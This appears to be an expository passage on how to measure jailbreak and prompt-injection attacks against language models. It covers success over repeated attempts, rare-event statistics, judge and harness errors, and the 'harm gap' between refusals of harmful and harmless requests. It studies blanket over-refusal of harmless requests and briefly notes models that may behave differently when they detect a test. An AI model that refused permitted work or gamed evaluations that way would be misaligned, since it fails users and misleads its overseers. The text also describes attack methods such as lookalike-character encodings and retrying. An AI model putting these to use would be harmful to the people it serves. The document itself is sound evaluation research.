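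Changing the limit on responses can also change how an attack searches. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that sets the request in a fictional scenario with one that rewrites it repeatedly. On Vicuna, the fictional scenario scored 32% with one response, and rewriting scored 64% with up to 25. When both could use up to five, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. But rewriting had also gone from five separate searches to one, so the smaller number of responses may not explain its whole decline.

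### Attackers who do retry

One objection to one-attempt rates is that real attackers keep trying after a refusal. Feng et al. argue that an attacker can automate thousands of attempts and needs only one success, so the rate over many attempts is a better measure of risk. But He et al. point out that commercial providers limit how fast users can send requests, look for abuse and suspend accounts. Neither paper measures how often real attackers try.

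Success within K attempts is the right measure for an attacker who can make K attempts and recognise a success. Such an attacker could also send the unchanged request K times, so the baseline needs K attempts as well. In the example with rates of 2% and 6%, a defence that completely blocked the attack would cut success within five attempts from 27% to 10%. For an attacker with 200 attempts, the same defence would cut success only from 100% to 98%, and limiting the number of attempts would help much more.

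Since nobody knows the right K for every attacker, a study should show the success rate in both arms at every number of attempts it tested. This doesn't require a new experiment for each K. If a request succeeded in c of n independent responses, the chance that K responses chosen at random from those n include at least one success is:

1 − (number of ways to choose K from the n − c failures) ÷ (number of ways to choose K from all n)

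If 2 of 100 responses to a request succeed, a random draw of K = 25 of them has a 44% chance of including at least one success. Averaging this chance over all requests gives one point on the curve, and repeating the calculation for each K up to n, the number of responses per request, gives the rest.

Predicting results beyond n attempts requires assumptions about how success rates vary between requests. The simplest approach puts each request's observed rate into the K-attempt formula, but this treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, that approach was wrong by an average of 12.0 points, compared with 1.7 for their method, which allows for small but nonzero success rates.

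## What a rare success shows when a model usually refuses

In the invented example, the refusing assistant disclosed the confidential field in 2 of 200 runs under attack and in none of the 200 runs without an attack. A company might want to know whether any attack can make the assistant disclose the field, or how often the assistant discloses it. A test designed to find out whether disclosure is possible usually can't measure how often it happens.

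### Probes and prevalence estimates

A residual-risk probe tests whether a model that usually refuses can still fail. The tester may search for weak spots, change the attack after each refusal and concentrate on whichever requests look promising. One verified success shows that the model can still fail, however the tester found it.

A prevalence estimate measures how often a failure occurs in a population of requests or conversations. The tester has to specify that population, sample cases from it by a known method, and apply the same fixed procedure to each one. The tester also has to count the cases without a failure, because they make up most of the denominator.

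The freedoms that make a probe effective also mean that its success rate doesn't measure how common the failure is in use. A tester who tries only the hardest requests measures the rate for those requests, which can be far above the rate in use. The leaky assistant's disclosure rate was 90% in the test, compared with 9 disclosures per 10,000 real conversations.

Adapting an attack until it works causes a less obvious error. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success and the tester stops at the first success, dividing one by the number of attempts gives an estimated success rate of 4.7% on average, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%. If each attempt also builds on the last refusal, the chance of success changes during the search, so there is no single rate to estimate. If a report lists only the successful attacks, readers can't calculate a success rate because they don't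 know how many attempts were made.

Even with complete records, the success rate depends on the denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The success rate per user session was 12.7%. On a selected subset, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model. Everyone in the competition was trying to make the agents break their rules, so none of these figures measures how often agents do so in ordinary use.

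*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, so testing only whether any attack can succeed would not distinguish between them. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these rates also depend on who took part and which attacks they tried.

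Automated searches involve the same trade-off. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that these searches find extreme failures by shifting towards prompts that produce them, so the prompts no longer represent any independently chosen population. Chouldechova and colleagues say that automation has made red teaming (deliberately searching for a system's failures) less distinct from safety benchmarking, which makes it easier to mistake one kind of result for the other.

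An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low, because the outcome depends on the team's members, instructions, access and number of attempts.

### Two disclosures in 200 runs

Someone should read the refusing assistant's two disclosures before drawing any conclusion from them. When real successes are rare, most of the responses flagged by even a fairly good judge are false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the example of a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of other responses. If 5% of attacks really succeed, only about one in seven flagged responses is a real success. If 1% succeed, the proportion is about one in 34. A search for the exact contents of a confidential field should make far fewer mistakes, but it can still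 match by coincidence, and checking two transcripts takes only minutes.

If the disclosures are genuine, the assistant can disclose the field, which is what the probe was testing. The rate of disclosure is much less certain. For 2 disclosures in 200 attempts, the exact 95% interval is 0.1% to 3.6%, so the highest plausible rate is about thirty times the lowest. At the lower limit, the chance of two or more disclosures would be 2.5%, and at the upper limit, the chance of two or fewer would be 2.5%.

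The attack may not have caused either disclosure. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, takes the two disclosures as given and asks how they might have fallen between the arms by chance. The probability that both would land in the attack arm is:

(200 ÷ 400) × (199 ÷ 399) = 0.249

A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.50, so the lift of one percentage point is not distinguishable from zero. Pairing the runs by scenario gives the same p-value, because two scenarios that change would change in the same direction half the time by chance. With no disclosures in the baseline arm, the attack arm would have needed six disclosures for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

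### What a count of zero rules out

The baseline arm's zero doesn't mean that the assistant never discloses without an attack. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no disclosures in n independent runs is:

chance of no disclosures = (1 − p)^n

The upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small rates ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

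upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical research in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The company's zero in 200 runs gives an upper limit of 1.5%.

That limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits out of caution can backfire when later decisions rely on them. Suppose a second assistant disclosed in 10 of 2,000 runs, a rate of 0.5% with an upper limit of about 0.85%. A company that treated the limits as rates would prefer the second assistant to the first, which never disclosed, only because it had tested the second more.

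Two models in the SwarmLeak group chats had counts this low. Muse Glimmer 30B leaked in none of its 336 runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.9% on its leak rate. GLM 5.2 leaked in one of 168 runs against a single attacker, which gives an exact interval of 0.02% to 3.3%. Both calculations treat the runs as independent.

The runs were separate conversations, but they reused the same 12 work contexts, with 28 of Muse's 336 runs in each. If a model protects a hospital record under one strategy, it will probably protect the same record under another, so the second run adds less information than a run in a new work context would.

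This doesn't affect the limit for the average leak rate over those particular scenarios and strategies. It matters for conclusions about workplaces in general. A common correction divides the number of runs by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (runs per group − 1) × correlation within groups

With 28 runs per context and a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same context, the design effect is 3.7. The 336 runs are then equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 3.3%. If all the runs in a context always gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent runs and the limit would be 22%. The correction is approximate, and the correlation can't be estimated from a model that never leaked.

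Even a careful disclosure can leave readers confused about what was counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The report flagged 4 of 328 test prompts, and the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The report supports a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%, but it doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would have received one.

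### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change the view of someone unsure whether a model is safe. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

Suppose that a model's harm rate is either 0.1%, which would be too high, or 0.05%, which would be acceptable. It gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. The chance of that is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one:

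likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − 0.001)^520 ÷ (1 − 0.0005)^520 = 0.77

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance. If exactly one of the 520 responses had been harmful, the ratio would be 1.54 and the chance would be 61%. Either result is only weak evidence for one rate over the other.

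Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest change that a single result can produce within a testing budget. The ceiling for a clean result falls as harm becomes rarer, because a model that fails very rarely and one that fails half as often will both almost certainly pass. A clean test needs 458 prompts to cut the odds that the model has the higher rate tenfold if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but 46,049 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

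The table shows how each result multiplies the odds of the higher rate when the alternative is half that rate.

| Higher rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Whether the clean result or the single failure is stronger evidence depends on the rate. If p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate divided by the higher one, the logarithm of the ratio is about −np(1 − r) for a clean result and ln(1/r) − np(1 − r) for one failure. These are the same size, with opposite signs, when:

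p ≈ ln(1/r) ÷ [2n(1 − r)]

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a single failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 0.13%. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence. Between 0.13% and 0.27%, the clean result is stronger, though the failure still counts against the safer hypothesis. Above 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, one failure also supports the safer hypothesis. For example, a model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one that failed only once probably has a lower rate.

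One failure is also modest evidence because the two rates being compared differ only by a factor of two. If they were 0.1% and 0.001%, a single failure in 520 would multiply the odds of the higher rate by about 60. Kaur separately considers the hypothesis that the model cannot produce the harmful output at all. A reproduced failure is strong evidence against that hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio of 100 if the procedure has a 1% chance of a false positive. A result with no failures is hardly evidence either way. The probe tests this hypothesis, so one failure can settle whether the model can produce the output while leaving how often it does so almost unknown.

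The same reasoning covers attacks that search and adapt. Let q₁ be the chance that a whole attack campaign gets a harmful response from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. Then:

likelihood ratio when the campaign fails = (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

likelihood ratio when it succeeds = q₁ ÷ q₀

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean responses to lower the odds as much. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of model, the likelihood ratios for success and failure are both 1, and neither outcome helps to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't guarantee an informative test. A successful attack still shows a developer something to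 fix, but if a competition breaks every model, that fact alone is no evidence about which models are safer.

Kaur's argument assumes that trials are approximately independent, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. Measuring q₁ requires a model that testers already know is unsafe, and q₀ is even harder to measure. Both estimates may be wrong for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrative figures rather than measurements.

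The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts might be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

### Attacks that never arrive

Zero recorded successes mean little if the attack didn't reach the model or the judge couldn't recognise a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, tells reviewers who find a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long.

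In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a test harness, the software that sets up scenarios, runs a model through them and scores the results. The scenarios were supposed to contain malicious instructions in emails, files or databases. But the harness inserted an instruction only if a text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it ran the scenario without the attack and gave no warning. In 39 of 43 attack scenarios, the model never received the instruction.

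With accurate scoring, this fault would have created a false floor, because a model that obeyed every malicious instruction it saw could have scored at most 4 of 43, or 9%. The harness had instead reported a rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, because a second fault inflated the result. The harness counted a success whenever the model used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs on two models by checking what each tool call contained, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

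In the corrected harness, the attacks succeeded in none of Llama's 43 runs. This zero is more credible than most because Shaw's logs show that the model opened the content containing the attack in 41 of them. The model also completed the user's part of the task in 72% of the attack scenarios and passed all ten items of a simple tool-use test. However, zero successes in 41 runs is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and the attacks were fixed in advance. Shaw concludes only that the reported vulnerability does not appear in a valid test.

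Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten items of the tool test. An agent that can't use its tools can't misuse them, so Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable. If a judge scored its responses as refusals, they would be evidence only that the model couldn't do the task.

### Successes that the judge misses

In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight judge models labelled the same 900 responses to jailbreaks as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b.

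In a second set of 900 responses, the Llama judge labeled none as compliant, while the Claude Opus 5 judge labeled 179 (19.9%) as compliant. Applying the rule of three to Llama's zero would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the compliance rate. That limit accounts for sampling error, but not for a judge that misses compliant responses.

Llama's labels nevertheless matched those of the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the second set. Most of the matches were refusals, which made up 71.6% of the reference labels. Of the 128 responses that the reference judge labeled compliant, Llama labeled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. Many attacks wrap a harmful answer in fiction or present it as history, and the scoring instructions mentioned fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion. Bin Safi suggests that the smaller judges labeled responses by these surface features instead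 of by whether the responses contained harmful detail.

No perfect set of labels exists to decide which judges were right. Human annotators used slightly different categories and labelled only a sample, but they estimated compliance at 27.1% and 28.2% for the two sets, much closer to the estimates from the higher-scoring judges. Publishing the number of responses in each category would have exposed the problem immediately, since a tester who sees hundreds of evasions and almost no compliance should read some of the evasions.

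### When a low rate matters

Farajidizaji and colleagues argue that low leakage rates are not safe. A single field can identify a patient, and nobody can withdraw it once the assistant has posted it. An attacker can also start a new conversation after each failure. At GLM 5.2's observed rate of 0.6% per conversation, the K-attempt formula gives an even chance of a leak after about 116 conversations.

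This argument depends on both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts an attacker can make. One leak in 168 runs is a weak basis for estimating the rate. The interval runs from 0.02% to 3.3%, so an attacker could need anywhere from 21 to about 4,600 conversations for an even chance of a leak. GLM's only leak also came under one of the seven strategies, and if the other six never work, retrying them won't help. SwarmLeak also doesn't show how many conversations a real attacker could start before a colleague or a monitoring system noticed.

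A widely used model can receive enough ordinary queries to produce even a very rare harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, produce one such response a day on average. This is a strong reason to care about a tiny rate, provided that the rate applies to the queries the model actually receives.

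Angell and colleagues also asked several small models the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly, with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once with its most likely response. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

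Some of the increase could come from the judge, because its false positives also accumulate over 10,000 responses. The same judge flagged far fewer questions for Olmo than for Llama, which suggests that the models' real behaviour also contributes. But at rates this low, the judge's accuracy matters as much as the number of samples.

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, recommend about three responses per prompt because larger samples revealed little more in their tests. But they drew at most five, so their curves could not show failures that appear only after hundreds or thousands of responses. They also found that success rates became less stable as models refused more often, because each estimate was then based on only a few successes.

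### Forecasts from small tests

It is seldom practical to test a model on as many queries as it will receive in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from a much smaller test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a 0.1% chance will probably not produce the behaviour on one try, but it is still riskier than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

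Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities of success. Jones and colleagues fit a line relating the ten highest probabilities in the test to how rare such queries are. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest expected probability towards zero by a constant factor.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of success and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be −2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and −1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. Both are far higher than the probability for any query in the test.

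When the method forecast from 900 queries to 90,000 in misuse tests, its predicted highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of its forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts remained accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled repeated responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword.

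The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt or users who find new applications, and they extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also point out that an optimised search for failures can find behaviour so rare that it would never occur in practice, or miss behaviour that would occur.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities from fewer responses. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the model's weights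 and still relies on a judge.

Their results also show that an estimate for one wording of a question may not hold for another. One harmful question had a probability of roughly one in a million on Phi-4, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a probability of 19%. Estimates for 30% of the reworded questions predicted the highest risks among the other 70%. However, the researchers split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" questions had similar rewordings in the test set. This is an easier task than forecasting what new users will ask.

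More recent methods reach lower probabilities in narrower settings. To estimate the probability of a rare event for one fixed prompt, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to produce the event and then reweight the copy's responses in a similar way. They tested events as rare as one in a billion, chosen so that they could check the estimates independently. On GPT-2, a very small and old model, 95% of repeated estimates using 128 samples each were off by a factor of about sixteen or less, on average across events rarer than one in ten million.

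Eshra and colleagues instead estimate rates over a population of prompts for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with only 200 evaluations. But they generate the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and they look for excessively long or repetitive responses. They say the rates are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how common such responses are in use.

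In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. The share of responses that fail is an estimate of how common failures are in a known population of conversations. For six of nine categories of prohibited content, this estimate predicted the rate after release better than a test made up of difficult prompts. Predictions of whether failures would become more or less common were correct 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

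The simulation was most useful when rates changed substantially. For categories whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, using the old model's failure rate as the prediction for the new model worked at least as well as the simulation in six of nine comparisons. The conversations also began with an earlier model's responses, and users may say different things to a new model.

A random sample of traffic also contains few very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, the rule of three implies that a sample needs about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of including it even once. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its method as a complement to red teaming, which can find such a failure much sooner but can't measure how often it will happen.

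## When blanket refusal hides differences between models

In the invented example, the refusing assistant kept the confidential field secret in 198 of 200 runs under attack. It may have recognised what the attacker wanted, or it may refuse any message that looks like the attack, including a harmless one from a customer. The company can't tell which from these runs, because every request came from an attacker. To find out, it would have to send harmless requests in the same format and count the refusals.

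The problem is most obvious with encoded attacks, which disguise a harmful request with altered characters or a cipher. The attacker hopes the model can still read the request but that its safety training did not cover text in that form. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven papers on attacks that transform requests. Only one reported how often models refused harmless requests after the same transformation.

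### The harm gap

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, so that a model could not separate the two sets by topic. Each model received every request in plain form and in an encoded form, which swaps some letters for lookalikes from another alphabet and adds a short template announcing the encoding. Their main measure is the harm gap:

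harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The harm gap is 100 points for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and zero for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, whether it refuses everything or nothing.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap |
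|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |
| Highest minus lowest | 57 | 15 | | 8 | 69 | |

The encoding shrank the range across models from 57 points to 8 on harmful requests but widened it from 15 points to 69 on harmless ones. In simulations, four identical models typically differed by about 4 points on the encoded harmful requests, and by no more than 7 in 95% of cases, so a range of 8 is barely more than chance would produce.

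Llama and Qwen had almost the same harm gap in plain text. When requests were encoded, Llama refused 99% of the harmful ones and refused harmless ones just as often, while Qwen refused 91% of the harmful ones and still had a harm gap of 61 points. Llama therefore looks slightly safer if only the encoded harmful requests are counted.

Lift does not show this difference either. If every response except a refusal counted as a success, the attack's lift would be −7 points on Llama, 1 on Qwen, 2 on Tülu and −53 on Mistral. The harm gap is also ambiguous without the two refusal rates it compares, because a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has the same gap as one that refuses 100% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones.

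A model might refuse every request simply because it cannot read the encoding. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked the models to decode the requests, and each model decoded at least 78% of each set. However, the judge also counted a response as a refusal if it merely repeated the request or was unrelated to it. Two other models classified a sample of the responses the judge had counted as refusals, and they put 49% and 63% of the sample in that category. Leaving out responses that repeated the request changed each harm gap on this encoding by less than its margin of error.

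The plain harmless requests also revealed a fault in a second judge, which Zhang and colleagues had tried using to decide whether each response was a successful jailbreak. It labeled 61% to 70% of responses to these requests as successful jailbreaks, although the requests contained neither an attack nor a harmful goal. On harmful requests, its success rate was within one percentage point of the share of responses that were not refusals, so it was only detecting that the model had not refused. Zhang and colleagues discarded its results and reported no attack success rates.

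### Template-only requests

An encoded request differs from a plain one in both its characters and its template. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues added a template-only arm, which puts the same template around an unaltered request. The change in harm gap from plain to template-only is the template's effect, and any further change from template-only to encoded comes from the characters. They reran all three arms together, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

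| Model | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, template only | Harm gap, encoded | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

The template alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless, undisguised requests from 10% to 83%. Most of Llama's loss comes from the template, but without the template-only arm, a reader would attribute it to the altered characters. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the altered characters accounted for nearly all of the loss.

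Mistral refused more harmful requests under attack, rising from 37% in plain form to 60% with the template and 91% when encoded. Its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 12% and then 64%. From plain to encoded, refusals rose by 54 points for harmful requests and 63 for harmless ones, so the format itself induced refusals and did not make Mistral better at recognising harm. The format may have had the same effect on the other three models, but they already refused more than 90% of harmful requests in plain form, so most of the increase could only show on harmless ones.

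Mistral's middle figures are less certain than the rest. In the template-only arm, 38% of its responses triggered the repetition check, which can't distinguish a response that only repeats a readable request from one that quotes the request and then answers it.

Role-play and hypothetical framings can be tested in the same way. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) used harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, and an 8-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of its responses. Measuring how much of this refusal the framing caused would require the model's refusal rate for the same requests worded plainly.

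### A ceiling or a loss of discrimination

The models refused 91% to 99% of the encoded harmful requests, close to the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations, true equalisation and what they call saturation. Equalisation would mean that the models stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If the cause was saturation, the models became more likely to refuse any request, but the refusal rate for harmful requests had no room to rise while the rate for harmless ones caught up.

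Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, treats these as separate quantities. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals:

discriminability = z(harmful refusal rate) − z(harmless refusal rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(harmful refusal rate) + z(harmless refusal rate)]

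Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means the model is more likely to refuse requests of any kind. Across 13 models, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the developer's standing instructions mainly changed this tendency. Making the instructions more specific lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while discriminability stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. They tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

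A change in willingness to refuse can shrink the harm gap by itself. A model with a discriminability of 2 might refuse 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, a gap of 68 points. If it became much more willing to refuse but its discriminability stayed the same, it might refuse 99.9% and 84%, a gap of 16 points.

By these formulas, Llama's discriminability in plain text was about 2.7. If that had stayed the same while its refusals of harmless requests rose to 99%, it would have refused practically every harmful request, and it actually refused 99 of 100. A difference of one request is too small to show whether Llama lost its ability to discriminate, which makes its harm gap of zero, the study's most striking result, the hardest to interpret.

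The other three models give more evidence of a real loss. Given their discriminability on plain text and how often they refused encoded harmless requests, they should have refused between 98% and 99.5% of encoded harmful requests. They refused 91% to 93%, a larger shortfall than chance would usually produce. This calculation assumes that the normal-curve model describes refusals well, and 100 requests per condition are too few to establish that. Zhang and colleagues say that settling the question would take a model whose refusal rate for encoded harmful requests is well below the ceiling, or a graded measure of refusal.

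### One model at three stages of training

The four models differ in many ways besides their safety training. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version after each stage of training. It first learns from example answers, then from comparisons between answers, and finally from rewards for answers that a program can check. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions.

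| After training on | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100% | 45% | 55 | 99% | 79% | 20 |
| Comparisons | 96% | 17% | 79 | 90% | 61% | 29 |
| Checkable rewards | 96% | 16% | 80 | 94% | 48% | 46 |

Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% at the first stage to 94% at the last. That change could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and a benchmark without harmless requests would show either no effect of training or a slight loss of safety. Over the same stages, the encoded harm gap rose by 26 points, with a 95% interval of 14 to 38.

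However, the training did not stop the encoding from reducing the harm gap. The gap was 35 points smaller for encoded requests than for plain ones after the first stage and 34 points smaller after the last, because training improved the gap for both kinds of request by about the same amount.

This conclusion depended on the plain requests, which an earlier version of the analysis lacked. In that version, the model refused fewer encoded harmless requests after training, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that training was repairing the damage done by encoding. They withdrew the claim after results on the plain requests showed that the model had mostly become less likely to refuse harmless requests in any form.

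### A different encoding

Zhang and colleagues also tried an encoding that uses bold mathematical letters. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 18 points instead of zero. Qwen's gap was 77 points (86% and 9%) and Tülu's was 38 (44% and 6%). Mistral could not read this encoding and refused everything, so its result doesn't show whether it can recognise harm.

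Encoded attacks therefore do not always produce near-identical refusal rates on harmful requests. The rates differed by 42 points among the three models that could read the bold letters. But those rates alone would make Llama look safer than Tülu, even though Tülu's harm gap was twice as large.

Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99% to 59% when the encoding changed, so its high refusal rate on one encoding was a poor guide to how it would handle another. This counts against a possible defence of blanket refusal, which is that refusing all text in lookalike characters might do little harm because few legitimate users write that way. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether blanket refusal is the right behaviour.

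The study covers only four small open models, and the lookalike encoding was the only one of seven that passed the study's checks on all four. Encodings with larger harm gaps tended to fail those checks, which may make the loss look more typical than it is. The size of the effect on the strongest current models is unknown.

### Refusals by a guardrail and by the model behind it

Many deployed systems put a guardrail in front of the model, a separate classifier that blocks requests it considers unsafe. The system's refusal rate then combines the guardrail's blocks with the model's own refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two.

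The guardrails in question return a fixed message when they block a request, and the model never receives it. Each refusal therefore has only one source. The researchers counted blocks by searching for the exact message, and used a judge to count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses:

guardrail's share = blocks ÷ (blocks + model refusals)

In one experiment, WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, ran in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B. Each condition had 100 harmful requests.

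| What WildGuard received | Blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91, depending on the model | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request behind the encoding | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The condition in the last row cannot occur in a deployed system, because an attacker who encodes a request does not send the original with it. It can occur in a test, where the software stores both versions and may pass the original to the guardrail by mistake. This mistake cut attack success from between 25% and 48% to 1%, which a reader could easily mistake for better detection. Zhang and colleagues examined other released test software and found that its design made the same error easy to make, but they did not find any published results inflated by it.

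When a model refuses often on its own, it can be hard to notice that its guardrail does nothing. InternVL3 with WildGuard refused 91 of 100 harmful requests in images, and InternVL3 with a guardrail that can read images refused all 100. WildGuard was responsible for none of the 91 refusals, while the other guardrail was responsible for 99 of the 100.

Testing harmless requests also helps show whether a guardrail can tell them from harmful ones. When requests came as images, WildGuard blocked none of the 100 harmful or 200 harmless requests, because the images never reached it. With text, it blocked all 100 harmful requests, but also 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Llama Guard 3, another text guardrail, blocked 81 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. WildGuard looks better on harmful requests alone, but its two block rates differ by 22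 percentage points, compared with 71 for Llama Guard 3.

### Blocks that prevent nothing

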